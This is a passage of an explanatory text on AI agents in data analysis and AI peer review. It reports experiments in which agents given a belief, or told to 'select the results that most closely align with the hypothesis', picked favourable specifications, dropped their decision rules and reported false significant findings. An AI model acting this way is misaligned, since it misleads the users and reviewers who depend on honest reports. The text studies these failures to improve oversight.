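The methods in the previous section were compared by a score, so the agent's judgment of them could be right or wrong. Many research questions have no such score. A competent colleague could defend most of the biologist's 24 specifications, so the agent can choose freely among them, and its choice can decide the finding.

Researchers call this freedom *analytic flexibility*, or researcher degrees of freedom. Gelman and Loken argued in a 2013 paper that it can mislead people even when they aren't fishing for a result, a problem they called the garden of forking paths. Suppose the biologist notices that some images are blurred, drops them and finds a clear effect. She ran only one analysis, but with slightly different images she might have kept them all, and her p-value doesn't account for the choices she would have made then.

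Giving many teams the same data can show how much the choices matter. *The replication crisis has led to positive structural, procedural, and community changes* describes a project in which 70 teams tested the same nine hypotheses on one set of brain scans. No two teams prepared the scans the same way, and the differences affected their conclusions. A single team can also vary the choices itself and publish the whole range of results. *The multiplicity of analysis strategies jeopardizes replicability* lists several versions of this approach, including *multiverse analysis* and *specification curve analysis*.

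### Seventy-three teams and one question

Two experiments on AI agents build on a study in which human teams disagreed about the effect of immigration. In *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis reveals a hidden universe of uncertainty*, Breznau, Rinke and colleagues (2022) asked 161 researchers in 73 teams to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies such as pensions and unemployment benefits. The project began in 2018. According to *The reliability of replications*, volunteer teams first tried to reproduce the numbers in a 2014 article by Brady and Finnigan, which had found no general effect. The teams then designed their own tests using the same international surveys.

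Their results ranged from large negative effects to large positive ones. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, later randomly sampled 20 of the teams. On average, 22% of a team's models showed that immigration significantly reduced support, 19% that it significantly increased it, and the rest were compatible with no effect. Breznau and colleagues had recorded every decision they could identify in each team's work, but more than 95% of the variation in the numerical results remained unexplained.

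The teams may have disagreed partly because they were answering different questions. Engzell (2023), in *A universe of uncertainty hiding in plain sight*, objected that they had tested several hypotheses, since they could choose between two measures of immigration and among six kinds of policy. A team that studies how a large immigrant population affects support for pensions can disagree with a team that studies how new arrivals affect support for public housing, and both can be right. Breznau and Rinke (2023), in *Reply to Engzell*, answered that they had wanted to reproduce a common situation, in which researchers have a hypothesis and some data that seem suitable for testing it. An agent faces the same situation when a user asks it a question in ordinary language. The user may then read "immigration reduces support" without noticing which of the twelve possible questions the agent answered.

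It's less clear how far the researchers' own views mattered. In one version of their abstract, Breznau and colleagues reported that prior beliefs barely predicted the results. But Borjas and Breznau reanalysed the data in 2026 and found that teams opposed to immigration tended to report negative effects and teams in favour of it tended to report positive ones. Both findings can be true, because two groups can have different averages even when most of the variation lies within each group.

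### Agents with opposing beliefs

Miao and colleagues tested whether a belief would have the same effect on AI agents, using Claude Code with the model Sonnet 4.6. The researchers told half of the agents that they were scientists who wanted much tougher immigration laws and believed that immigration undermines support for redistribution, and told the rest that they were scientists with the opposite views. All the agents were instructed to analyse the data rigorously and to trust their own judgement about which findings were most credible, but none were asked for a particular result.

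Each agent worked through ten rounds. In every round it fitted ten specifications, varying the outcome, the measure of immigration, the statistical model, the countries, the years, how it built its variables and the control variables. It could see all its earlier results, and each round's instructions began by telling it to recall its perspective. After the tenth round it had to choose one of its 100 specifications as its finding.

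Twenty agents did this for each belief. Miao and colleagues repeated the experiment with three other disputed questions, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. The four experiments produced 160 reports in all. The results below come from the reports that passed review by another AI agent.

On immigration, the two groups' average estimates of how much welfare support would change if a country's share of immigrants rose by one percentage point differed by 0.020, or two percentage points. The gap between human teams with opposing views was 0.028, so the agents reproduced 72% of it. The agents' reports also followed their assigned beliefs on the other three questions.

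The agents' reports would also have looked more conclusive than the human ones. A Z-statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and analysts usually call a result significant when its Z-statistic is above about 2 or below about −2. The average gap in Z-statistics was 5.7 between the two groups of agents and 0.6 between the human groups.

The researchers then removed the true relationship by shuffling the immigration figures among the roughly 107 combinations of country and survey year. The gap shrank by 60%, to 0.008. Shuffled data still contain chance patterns, and these differ between specifications, so an agent can still find both positive and negative results to choose from. The gap may have been larger with the real data simply because they allowed a wider range of results. The difference doesn't mean that the agents were responding to evidence, because both groups had the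 same evidence and it gave them no reason to disagree.

### How a belief entered the analysis

Because the agents logged every specification, Miao and colleagues could trace how the gap grew. In the first round, agents with opposing beliefs got almost identical average results on all four questions. The averages then moved apart over the next nine rounds as the agents tried different kinds of analysis. The final choice widened the gap further, because agents tended to report a specification whose result suited their belief better than their last-round average did. Miao and colleagues call the growth up to the tenth round *exploration* and the increase from the final choice *selection*, and both contributed substantially to the gap on every question.

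Two agents show how exploration can go wrong without an obvious mistake. Both fitted simple models and found small negative effects of immigration. The agent opposed to immigration recorded this as a consistent negative finding. The agent in favour of immigration said that differences between countries probably distorted the result, and decided to compare each country with itself over time. This is a standard concern, and a reviewer would probably approve of it. But the agent raised it when the result went against its position, while the other agent accepted the same numbers.

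The choice of immigration measure influenced the answer most. Miao and colleagues pooled the specifications from both groups and from a third group with no stated belief, and kept the 4,392 that passed AI review, 71% of which gave a negative estimate. After adjustment for the other choices, using the *stock* of immigrants (the share of residents born abroad) cut the odds of a positive estimate to about a tenth, while using the *flow* (how many people had recently moved) made the odds about five times higher. Compared with agents opposed to immigration, agents in favour of it had 2.2 times the odds of using flows and 0.62 times the odds of using stocks.

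This looks very much like Engzell's objection, since stocks and flows arguably belong to different questions. To test that, Miao and colleagues reran the experiment with the outcome and the measure of immigration fixed in advance. A gap remained, so the agents could produce one without changing the question.

A single report also leaves out much of the uncertainty. Across the pooled specifications, the middle 95% of estimates covered a range of 0.040, nearly three times the average width of an individual analysis's 95% confidence interval (0.014). That interval describes how much the estimate might change with a different sample of people, but not with a different analyst.

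### What the reviewers could see

An agent running GPT-5.4 reviewed the 160 opposing reports and approved 137 (86%). Its pass rates for opposing beliefs didn't differ significantly on any of the four questions. Miao and colleagues also had three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field review 40 of the reports. These experts didn't know that the analyst was an AI or which belief it had been given. At least two of the three approved 31 of the 40 reports (78%).

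These reviewers read only a structured summary of the agent's work, which listed the outcome, the measure of immigration or other exposure, the sample, the control variables, the model and the method for calculating uncertainty. Miao and colleagues chose this format because it resembles what a reader learns from a typical publication. The reviewers could not have seen a bug in the code or the other 99 specifications. Another agent had already checked the statistical inference in each final script and repaired it where necessary, so the pass rates describe the reports after any corrections.

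The reviewers had to decide whether a competent researcher could defend the analysis as one reasonable way to answer the question. They were told not to count a choice as a mistake just because they would have chosen differently. Under that standard, two reports with opposite conclusions can both deserve to pass.

The experts often disagreed. Miao and colleagues measured agreement between pairs of experts with Gwet's AC1, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. They preferred it to the more common kappa, which can be misleadingly low when most items pass. The average was 0.30. Since the experts passed 69% of the reports on average, this implies that two experts gave the same verdict about 60% of the time. They would have agreed about 57% of the time if each had approved 69% of the reports at random.

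The AI reviewer agreed with the majority of the experts on 28 of the 40 reports (70%), for an AC1 of 0.52. Because both sides approved most reports, they would have agreed on between 62% and 70% of the reports even if their verdicts had been unrelated, depending on how many the AI approved.

The reviews are therefore weak evidence that any particular report was sound. A stricter panel might have rejected many of the reports, but nothing suggests it would have rejected one side's more than the other's.

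### A stated belief and a direct instruction

Alizadeh and colleagues used the same immigration question but got a different result. They tested Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5, running each agent 20 times with each of three prompts. Before running any analysis, the agent wrote a plan of up to 750 words. It then carried out the plan, listed its estimates and concluded that the data supported the hypothesis, didn't support it or couldn't be used to test it. The researchers told the agent to follow its plan and not to tune the results, and that the earlier study had found no general effect.

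This design separates the estimates from the *verdict*, the sentence stating what the estimates mean. In human research, too, the verdict can differ from what the estimates suggest. Alizadeh and colleagues note that in the original study, the share of a team's results that supported the hypothesis explained only about a third of the variation in the teams' conclusions.

With the ordinary prompt, Claude Code produced an average of 53 estimates per run and Codex 18, compared with 16 for the sampled human teams. Claude Code found support for the hypothesis in 2 of its 20 runs, and Codex in 3.

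A second prompt opened by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and that it favoured tougher immigration laws. The estimates barely changed, with both agents' averages moving from −0.008 to −0.007 standard deviations, slightly away from the stated belief. Supportive verdicts rose from 2 to 5 for Claude Code and from 3 to 4 for Codex. These increases could easily be chance, but with only 20 runs per prompt, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on verdicts.

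Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that the belief changed the agents' methods but not their answers. Claude Code, for instance, included more countries, and Codex more often controlled for fixed differences between countries and years. But the evidence that the belief changed the methods is weaker than the summary suggests. None of the changes in individual choices was statistically detectable, and some of the 193 choices the researchers examined would have shifted by chance. The changes in the two agents were also unrelated to each other.

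The third prompt was much more direct. It instructed the agent to explore defensible approaches and "select the results that most closely align with the hypothesis". (The paper's methods section instead describes this prompt as an instruction to audit the earlier finding of no effect.) Claude Code's supportive verdicts rose from 2 of 20 to 18 of 20. Its estimates changed much less. The share that were significantly negative rose from 18.7% to 26.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

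In a typical run, about three quarters of the estimates still failed to support the hypothesis, yet the written conclusion was that the data supported it. Someone who had asked for this conclusion would hardly be surprised, but a reader who saw it without the prompt could be misled.

### What happened to the decision rule

Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts to missing decision rules. With the ordinary prompt, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans said in advance what would count as support, for example significantly negative estimates for at least four of the six policies. (The paper elsewhere gives this number as 12.) With the instruction to favour the hypothesis, only 8 plans did. At least 10 of the 12 runs without a rule then ended with a verdict of support, compared with 2 of 9 under the ordinary prompt.

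But the missing rules in the plans can't explain the whole change. Only three fewer plans had a rule, while 16 more runs ended in support. Since 18 runs ended in support and only 12 lacked a rule, at least 6 of the 8 runs with a rule must have ended in support, compared with none of the 11 under the ordinary prompt.

The conclusions changed more than the plans. Ten conclusions quoted a rule from the plan under the ordinary prompt, but only two did after the instruction. In several runs, Claude Code apparently wrote down a rule and then left it out when judging the results. Openly loosening the standard was less common. Alizadeh and colleagues found it in three runs. In one of them, the agent acknowledged that its conclusion depended on which summary of the results it used, then picked the more lenient one.

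Codex reacted differently to the same instruction. Its supportive verdicts rose only from 3 to 5, and its share of significantly negative estimates barely changed (23.4% to 24.7%). Three of its plans stated a decision rule, up from none. It also more often used rules that accepted a negative result for either stocks or flows, which gives the hypothesis two chances to succeed. Its share of significantly positive estimates, which contradict the hypothesis, fell from 15.8% to 5.0%. Alizadeh and colleagues take this fall as a sign that the instruction wasn't steering Codex, but steering would produce the same fall. The confidence intervals overlapped here too, so the change may be due to chance.

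Other studies have found that explicit requests can lead agents to inflate estimates, while suggesting a direction has only modest effects. Agents can also report false findings when the request names no hypothesis. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for one compelling, defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol did so 88% of the time. A single test chosen in advance would be significant 5% of the time.

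### Why the two experiments disagree

Both experiments found that an agent can reach different conclusions from the same data depending on its prompt. Their results conflict on whether a stated belief is enough to change the conclusion. The table shows the main differences between the experiments.

| | Miao and colleagues | Alizadeh and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 as a check | Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 |
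| Comparison | Two opposing beliefs | One belief and no stated belief |
| Mentions of the belief | At the start and a reminder in every round | At the start |
| Plan written before any results | No | Yes |
| Specifications per run | 100 | 53 for Claude Code and 18 for Codex, on average |
| Final report | One chosen specification | All estimates and a verdict |
| Outcome measured | The chosen estimate | The average estimate and the verdict |
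| Effect of a stated belief | Gap of 0.020 | No detectable change |

The findings conflict partly because the studies measured different outcomes. If an agent runs 50 specifications and bases its conclusion on the five most favourable, the average estimate across all 50 stays the same. Miao and colleagues looked only at the specification the agent picked, so the same behaviour would appear in their results as a large change in the estimate. Alizadeh and colleagues report that the direct instruction changed the verdicts but not the estimates, which may be much the same thing that Miao and colleagues call selection.

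The agents' choice of a result can't account for everything, because in the experiment by Miao and colleagues the averages had already moved apart by the tenth round, before the agents made that choice. When Alizadeh and colleagues stated a belief, they saw no such movement in the averages and little in the verdicts.

The order of the work may explain more. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, agents with opposing beliefs got nearly identical results in the first round and diverged only once they could react to what they had found. Alizadeh and colleagues made their agents plan the whole analysis before seeing any results, so most of those agents' specifications may resemble that first round. The plans didn't bind the agents completely, since Claude Code ran about 2.6 times as many specifications as its plans implied. But when agents have to write a plan and follow it, their beliefs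 have fewer chances to influence the next step.

The prompts also differed in strength. Miao and colleagues reminded the agent of its perspective ten times and told it to trust its own judgement about which findings were credible. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief once and added rules against tuning the results. Comparing two opposing beliefs should also produce a larger difference than comparing one belief with none, perhaps twice as large if the two beliefs have equal and opposite effects.

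Forcing the agent to choose one result out of 100 probably mattered too, because it kept the agent from reporting mixed evidence. Listing all the estimates allows an agent to do so, and most of the runs by Alizadeh and colleagues ended without support for the hypothesis.

The choice between Claude Code and Codex is a less likely explanation, because Miao and colleagues found a gap with both. Another possible explanation is that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were harder to sway because they are newer than the models Miao and colleagues used, but neither experiment compared older and newer versions of the same model. Gunsilius and colleagues warn that specific findings about how AI agents behave tend to be short-lived.

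Newer models can still select favourable results. Gunsilius and colleagues had GPT-6-Luna analyse immigration data from this line of research, then reran the agent on random subsets of the data. The agent explicitly tried to restrain its own search, but it chose its original analysis 2.42 times as often when that analysis gave a significant result as when it didn't.

Neither Miao and colleagues nor Alizadeh and colleagues tested the separate effects of the reminders, the advance plan and the forced choice. The advance plan would be the most useful to test, because people can easily require one. It would be enough to repeat the original experiment with Sonnet 4.6, keep the beliefs and the reminders, and make each agent commit to its 100 specifications before it sees a result. If the gap disappeared, it would be much less risky for the biologist to tell her agent what she expects the drug to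 do, provided she made it plan the analysis first.

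## How human and automated reviewers differ

Human experts and an AI reviewer passed similar shares of the reports in Miao and colleagues' experiment, but this doesn't show whether they notice the same problems. A biologist would gain from asking both if they miss different errors, but if they miss the same ones, she needs a check other than a reviewer.

### Predicting a conference's decision

The strongest evidence for automated review comes from predicting which papers a conference will accept. Yamada and colleagues had their Automated Reviewer write five reviews of each paper, then had the same model act as chair and decide whether to accept it. They compared these decisions with the real ones at ICLR, a large machine-learning conference.

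The Automated Reviewer reached a *balanced accuracy* of 69% on papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% on papers from 2025, whose outcomes the model can't have learned in training. Balanced accuracy averages the share of accepted papers that the reviewer accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects, so guessing gives about 50%. A reviewer that rejected every paper from 2017 to 2024 would have been right 65% of the time, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 50%.

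The human figure, also 66%, comes from a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference. Two committees independently reviewed the same papers, so the figure measures how well one committee's decisions predict the other's.

| | Human committee | Automated Reviewer, 2017–2024 | Automated Reviewer, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Balanced accuracy | 66% | 69% | 66% |
| Share of rejected papers it accepted | 17% | 45% | 52% |
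| Share of accepted papers it rejected | 52% | 17% | 17% |

The averages are similar, but the Automated Reviewer errs more often by accepting bad papers, while human reviewers err more often by rejecting good ones. Suppose a conference accepted 35 of 100 papers. At its rates for the older papers, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 29 of those 35 and another 29 of the 65 rejected papers, so half of the papers it accepted would be ones the conference had rejected. A committee with the human error rates would accept about 17 of the 35 and 11 of the 65. The comparison is rough because the two sets of papers come from different conferences. For keeping bad work out, the second row of the table matters more than the first.

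Predicting these decisions also differs from finding errors. Conferences choose papers partly for being new, important and clear, so they can reject a paper with no errors in it. They also don't look for most of the errors that matter here. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that NeurIPS asks reviewers to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line. If the committee never opened the code, neither its decision nor a correct prediction of that decision is good evidence of whether the code has bugs.

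The papers in the test were also mostly written by people. A researcher who writes carelessly has often analysed carelessly too, so a reviewer can partly judge the analysis by the writing. This may not work with agents. For example, the biologist's agent would describe its wrong average of 65 cells as clearly as the right one of 70.

The ICLR workshop reviewers who read The AI Scientist's three papers knew that some submissions came from an AI but not which. One paper scored 6, 7 and 6, enough for acceptance, and the other two fell short. The workshop accepted about 70% of submissions, so one acceptance in three is below average. Before submission, Yamada and colleagues had picked the most promising projects by hand. One of their criteria was that the code correctly implemented the idea, which a reader can't check from the finished paper.

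### What each kind of reviewer notices

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) compares human and AI reviews by breaking them down into single criticisms. In the study, 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The human reviews came from the journals, and the AI reviews came from agents running GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The agents could search the web and read any supplementary files and source code.

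For each criticism, a scientist from the same subfield decided whether it was correct. If it was, the scientist rated its significance. If it had at least some significance, the scientist also judged whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. The last column of the table gives the share of criticisms that earned the top rating on all three.

| Reviewer | Correct | Top rating on all three |
| --- | --- | --- |
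| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

All three AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but their correct points were more often important. GPT-5.2's lead in the last column was statistically significant, but the smaller leads of Claude and Gemini were not.

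The percentages depend partly on how much each reviewer wrote. The instructions limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper, while human reviewers made about nine on average. Kim and colleagues consider this limit a stricter bar for the AI reviewers, but it could also have helped them, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms will leave out minor ones such as typos. In total, the best human reviewers received 544 top ratings and GPT-5.2 received 259. So an author would find a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms worth acting on, but would learn of more real problems from the best human reviewer.

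The AI reviewers also found problems that people had missed. About 26% of their criticisms appeared in no human review, and the scientists rated 82% of these correct. Nearly half received the top rating on all three questions.

### AI reviewers resemble one another

Kim and colleagues then paired criticisms from different reviewers of the same paper and checked whether both made the same point about the same part of it. GPT-5.4 classified most of the pairs, and the researchers corrected for its error rate. The criticisms matched in 21% of pairs from two AI reviewers, compared with about 3% of pairs from two human reviewers.

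Some of that gap comes from the length of the reviews. Two human reviews with nine criticisms each form 81 pairs, so two or three shared points are a small percentage of the total. Two AI reviews with about four criticisms each form only about 16 pairs. At these lengths, the published rates imply roughly three or four matching pairs between two AI reviews and two or three between two human ones. The AI reviews still overlap much more, because their matches come from about four criticisms per review rather than nine.

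A single AI reviewer repeated 27% of a given human reviewer's criticisms and a second human reviewer repeated 26%, so adding an AI reviewer brought about as much variety as adding another person. But a panel made up only of AI reviewers would miss many of the criticisms people make. Together, the three AI reviewers commented on 83% of the things that the human reviewers had commented on, but made only 46% of their criticisms. They made 59% of the human criticisms that had the top rating on all three questions.

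### Recurring strengths and weaknesses

The scientists also wrote comments on what the AI reviewers did well and badly. Kim and colleagues sorted 260 comments into 16 kinds of weakness and 132 into six kinds of strength. These are the most common:

| Weakness | Comments | Strength | Comments |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not knowing what is normal in the field | 54 | Checking statistics and methods | 45 |
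| Making harsh or irrelevant demands | 46 | Reading the source code | 28 |
| Saying something was missing when it was there | 37 | Knowing technical details of a subfield | 27 |
| Repeating other AI reviewers | 28 | Spotting contradictions between sections | 15 |
| Being vague or long-winded | 24 | | |

In one review, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't publish enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The scientist replied that physicists at CERN keep this material within the collaboration and aren't expected to publish it. Kim and colleagues count the objection as a weakness of the AI reviewer, but an outsider's objection like this could also point to a bad custom that insiders have stopped noticing.

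Other mistakes are indisputable. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a paper on air pollution in China for ignoring a known bias in climate models, but the paper contained an equation and several lines of text about correcting that bias. Kim and colleagues think that agents lose such details when they have too many files to read and have to summarise them.

GPT-5.2's reading of code is more encouraging. It compared a formula in a physics paper with the authors' program and noticed that readers couldn't tell which of two versions the authors had used. No other reviewer of that paper had checked this. The scientist who rated the criticism said they rarely read code when reviewing because it takes so long.

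An AI reviewer might therefore help the biologist most with errors that show up in the code or the statistics. AI reviewers in the study caught faults such as treating related observations as independent, as she would if she counted 30 images from three dishes as 30 separate results. An AI reviewer would probably help less with the merged cells.

Later models haven't clearly improved at finding the problems that human reviewers find. Kim and colleagues built an automated test from the same reviews, using an AI judge that agreed with the scientists about as often as they agreed with each other. When models could make up to five criticisms per paper, 94% of GPT-5.4's criticisms were good, but it raised only 27% of the best human criticisms. Claude Opus 4.7 raised 39%, about the same as Opus 4.5. Allowing GPT-5.4 fifteen criticisms increased its share to 42%. The newest models might do better,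 but the fact that an AI reviewer didn't criticize a point was weak evidence that the point was sound.

### A conference with an AI review for every paper

In late 2025, the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence gave an AI review to all 22,977 papers that reached its full review stage. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the AI reviews took less than a day in total and cost under a dollar per paper. Each paper also had at least two human reviews. The researchers then tested whether the system finds errors and surveyed people on whether they liked its reviews.

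For the test, a language model inserted errors into papers that the conference had accepted the year before, producing 783 altered papers. The AAAI system, which examines a paper in several stages and criticises its own draft, found 64% of the errors. The same kind of model with a single prompt found 43%. The full system did best on errors in technical correctness (76%) and in the evaluation of the method (75%), and worst on errors about the significance of the work (45%). One stage looked specifically for errors about significance and found 53% of them, so the final reviews left out some that the system had already found.

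No human reviewers took this test, so it can't show whether people would have found more errors. The detection rate also doesn't count false alarms. The errors were changes to the text of a paper, where an attentive reader might notice them, whereas the biologist's agent could write a consistent report about its merged cells that gives a reader no sign of the mistake.

In the survey, authors and committee members gave 5,834 responses rating individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine qualities, with the largest lead (0.67 points) for identifying technical errors. On the other three, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors and make unhelpful suggestions.

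These ratings are opinions, and nobody checked whether the technical errors that respondents valued the reviews for finding were real. Participation was voluntary. Authors supplied 65% of the ratings of human reviews but only 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, so the overall scores partly compare two different groups of raters. The AI reviews also came without a score or recommendation, so people whose papers were rejected had less reason to resent them.

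Of the committee members who rated an AI review, 47% agreed that it had found concerns a person would have had difficulty catching, and 49% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. Only 14% said that it had changed their view of the paper. In the written comments, the most common complaint about the pilot was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance badly.

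### Where experts and AI judges part on agents' work

Both of those studies tested reviewers on papers submitted to journals and conferences. Pan and colleagues compared an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 5, with an experienced cell biologist on the work of microscopy agents. The biologist went through the saved files from 20 runs and marked each item on a checklist as passed or failed, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The two agreed on 87% of the 922 items that both decided.

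The judge passed 27% of the items that the expert failed, and failed 7% of the items that the expert passed. Because the expert's passes far outnumbered the fails, the two kinds of mistake nearly cancelled out, and the judge's overall pass rate was only two percentage points too high. That is accurate enough for comparing agents over hundreds of runs, but someone relying on the judge to find the faults in one analysis would miss more than a quarter of those the expert saw.

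The human expert and the automated judge agreed most on whether the agent had understood its input (kappa = 0.87) and least on whether it had chosen suitable tools (kappa = 0.47). The biologist's agent went wrong in its choice of tool. Using a different judge would hardly have helped, because Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the expert about equally well overall.

Kirgis and colleagues had experts judge entire research projects. They took the research questions from two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to produce a paper and $3,000 for running costs. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agent's papers as they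 would conference submissions.

The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The reviewer of the personas paper called the agent's choices of method "bizarre" and thought it had made them after seeing the results. In the other project, the agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. The reviewer called this "a huge leap". Both reviewers also objected to poorly justified data and found the papers very hard to read.

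The agents handled the computing. They ran hundreds of experiments, and the researchers found no sign that they had hidden or misrepresented results. Both agents dropped their more exciting claims when the evidence went against them, but they relied on small tests and settled early on the claims that remained. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a claim after five.

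AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts. While writing, each agent could send its draft to a helper agent that saw only the paper. The helpers never recommended acceptance, and in their final reviews they criticised the hand-picked test cases and the sweeping negative conclusion, as the experts did. But they listed the serious faults among many small ones. The agents gave all the faults similar weight and mostly responded by adding caveats, although the experiments needed to be redesigned.

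The agents also consulted outside reviewing tools, one of which recommended accepting early drafts. The others were much more critical, but both agents gave too much weight to the favourable verdict and mentioned it in their final reports. Relying on the most favourable of several reviews creates the same bias as reporting the best of several analyses.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the experts weren't impartial. They knew an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol, they saw nearly all the same failures. The quality of the AI reviews is harder to judge because both papers deserved rejection, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as perceptive.

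### How good the human standard is

Those experts had spent months on the same questions, whereas most reviewers have a few hours to assess a paper that is new to them. The supply of reviewers is also under strain. AAAI received about 15,000 submissions for 2025 and more than 30,000 for 2026, and had to nearly triple its committee. Careful checking takes even longer. In the study by Kim and colleagues, a scientist needed about four hours per paper just to rate criticisms other reviewers had written.

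Experts disagree a lot as well. NeurIPS ran its two-committee experiment in 2014 and 2021, and both times one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee accepted 25 of the same 100 papers, they would have about 12 or 13 in common, whereas two committees choosing at random would have about six.

Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate 908 of the criticisms. The two scientists agreed on whether a criticism was correct 86% of the time. But they considered most criticisms correct, so they would have agreed about 80% of the time by chance, judging by the reported kappa of 0.28. They gave the same significance rating 60% of the time. Zhang and Branson's two experts also often disagreed, so an AI reviewer that disagrees with one expert may agree with another.

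A more serious problem is that an expert may be unable to tell from the record whether the result is right. Pan and colleagues found a correlation of −0.03 between the cell biologist's checklist scores and how close each agent came to the published answer, though with only 20 runs the true correlation could be as high as about 0.4. Five of the runs got almost nothing right, yet the expert scored their process between 0.74 and 0.82 out of 1. The expert had the code, figures and logs but, like the AI judge, missed wrong answers in work that looked sound.

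Comparing an agent's answer with a published one avoids that problem only if the published answer is right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) reports this difficulty in a test of an agent that studies the inner workings of language models. The agent had to work out what individual *attention heads* do. These are the parts of a model that determine which earlier words it draws on. The researchers compared the agent's descriptions with those in six published analyses, and at first the agent seemed to do fairly well.

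Some of the agent's apparent mistakes came from doubtful labels in the published work. One analysis had described an attention head as attending to the previous word, but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. Haklay and colleagues then checked the head on 150 passages and found that the previous word received the most attention in only 42% of cases. Grading against the published label would therefore have penalized an agent for reporting its results accurately.

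Agreement with the published answer can also be misleading. Claude Opus 4.1, the model behind the agent, could recite the findings of at least one of the six analyses from memory, although it never mentioned recognising the task. For some others, it could guess a plausible answer without any experiments. To test whether the agent was using its evidence, the researchers mixed its experimental results with scrambled ones. Its accuracy dropped substantially once more than 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so it can't have been relying on memory alone.

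A simpler system, which received a fixed set of results and couldn't run its own experiments, matched the published answers about as well as the agent did. The comparison covered only the final answers, so the agent got no credit for testing its ideas, and a reader couldn't tell whether an answer came from an investigation or an informed guess.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a check that needs no expert answer. If two heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output, so the exchange can test whether heads grouped together behave alike. On all five tasks where they tried it, the experts' groups did better than random groups and better than the agent's average attempt. The agent's best attempt beat the experts on three of the five, but it had 15 attempts at each task, so luck may explain some of that. The check can show whether the heads in a group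 seem to share a job, but not whether anyone has described that job correctly.

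## Which safeguards supply independent evidence

Asking an agent to look for bugs makes it more cautious, and judges do better when they have a reference solution or the agent's logs and code. But the biologist has no reference solution for her 60 images, and she can't learn from the prompt or the logs how many cells they contain. Four other safeguards add information from outside the agent's reasoning: test data with a hidden answer, a plan written before anyone sees the results, a sample of other reasonable analyses, and an expert's check of randomly chosen cases.

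### Test data with a hidden answer

The biologist could ask a colleague to make artificial microscope images with a known number of cells and keep that number from the agent. If the agent's finished method counts 80 cells in images that contain 100, she learns, without reading any code, that it miscounts.

HEP-Ex-Bench, the particle-physics benchmark by Novák and colleagues, applies this idea on a large scale. An agent has up to 7.5 hours to write a program for one of four analyses, such as measuring the mass of the Higgs boson. It may search the web for published methods and practise on one simulated dataset. The researchers then freeze the program and run it offline on many other simulated datasets, which they call *sealed worlds* because the agent never sees the data or the true values behind them.

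The worlds come from simulated collisions in the CMS detector at CERN. For the Higgs mass task, the researchers built 40 worlds. They chose a mass and a production rate for the Higgs boson and added matching Higgs events to simulated background collisions. Some worlds contain no Higgs bosons. The researchers also changed how the simulated detector responds, so it might mismeasure momentum slightly or miss more particles. The random variation in the number of background collisions is larger than the number of Higgs events, so the size of a dataset doesn't reveal the signal.

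A program that always reports the real Higgs mass of 125 GeV (a unit physicists use for particle masses) will be wrong in a world where the mass is 115 GeV, but it could still score well by chance on one world. In a simplified simulation of seven kinds of flawed analysis, some flawed analyses outscored the expert's up to 35% of the time on a single world, but less than 0.5% of the time on twenty worlds.

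### How the score treats false confidence

On each world, the program reports a value *x* and an uncertainty *σ*. If the true value is *t*, then *z* = (*x* − *t*) / *σ* is the error measured in units of the claimed uncertainty. The program's penalty depends on how it compares with an expert's analysis of the same world, which has uncertainty *σ*_ref:

penalty = ln(*σ* / *σ*_ref) + ½(*z*² − 1)

The first term rewards a smaller stated uncertainty. The second averages zero when the stated uncertainty is accurate and grows when the program's errors are larger than stated. An agent can improve the first term by overstating its precision, but on average it loses more through the second. A further term penalises errors that point the same way in every world. The score is e^(−2 × total penalty), expressed as a percentage of the expert's score.

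The table applies these rules to five imaginary analyses of 40 worlds, in units where the expert's uncertainty is 1. Each score is an analysis's average penalty.

| Analysis | Claimed uncertainty | Actual errors | Penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As good as the expert's | 1 | Typical size 1 | 0 | 100% |
| Accurate but less precise | 2 | Typical size 2 | 0.69 | 25% |
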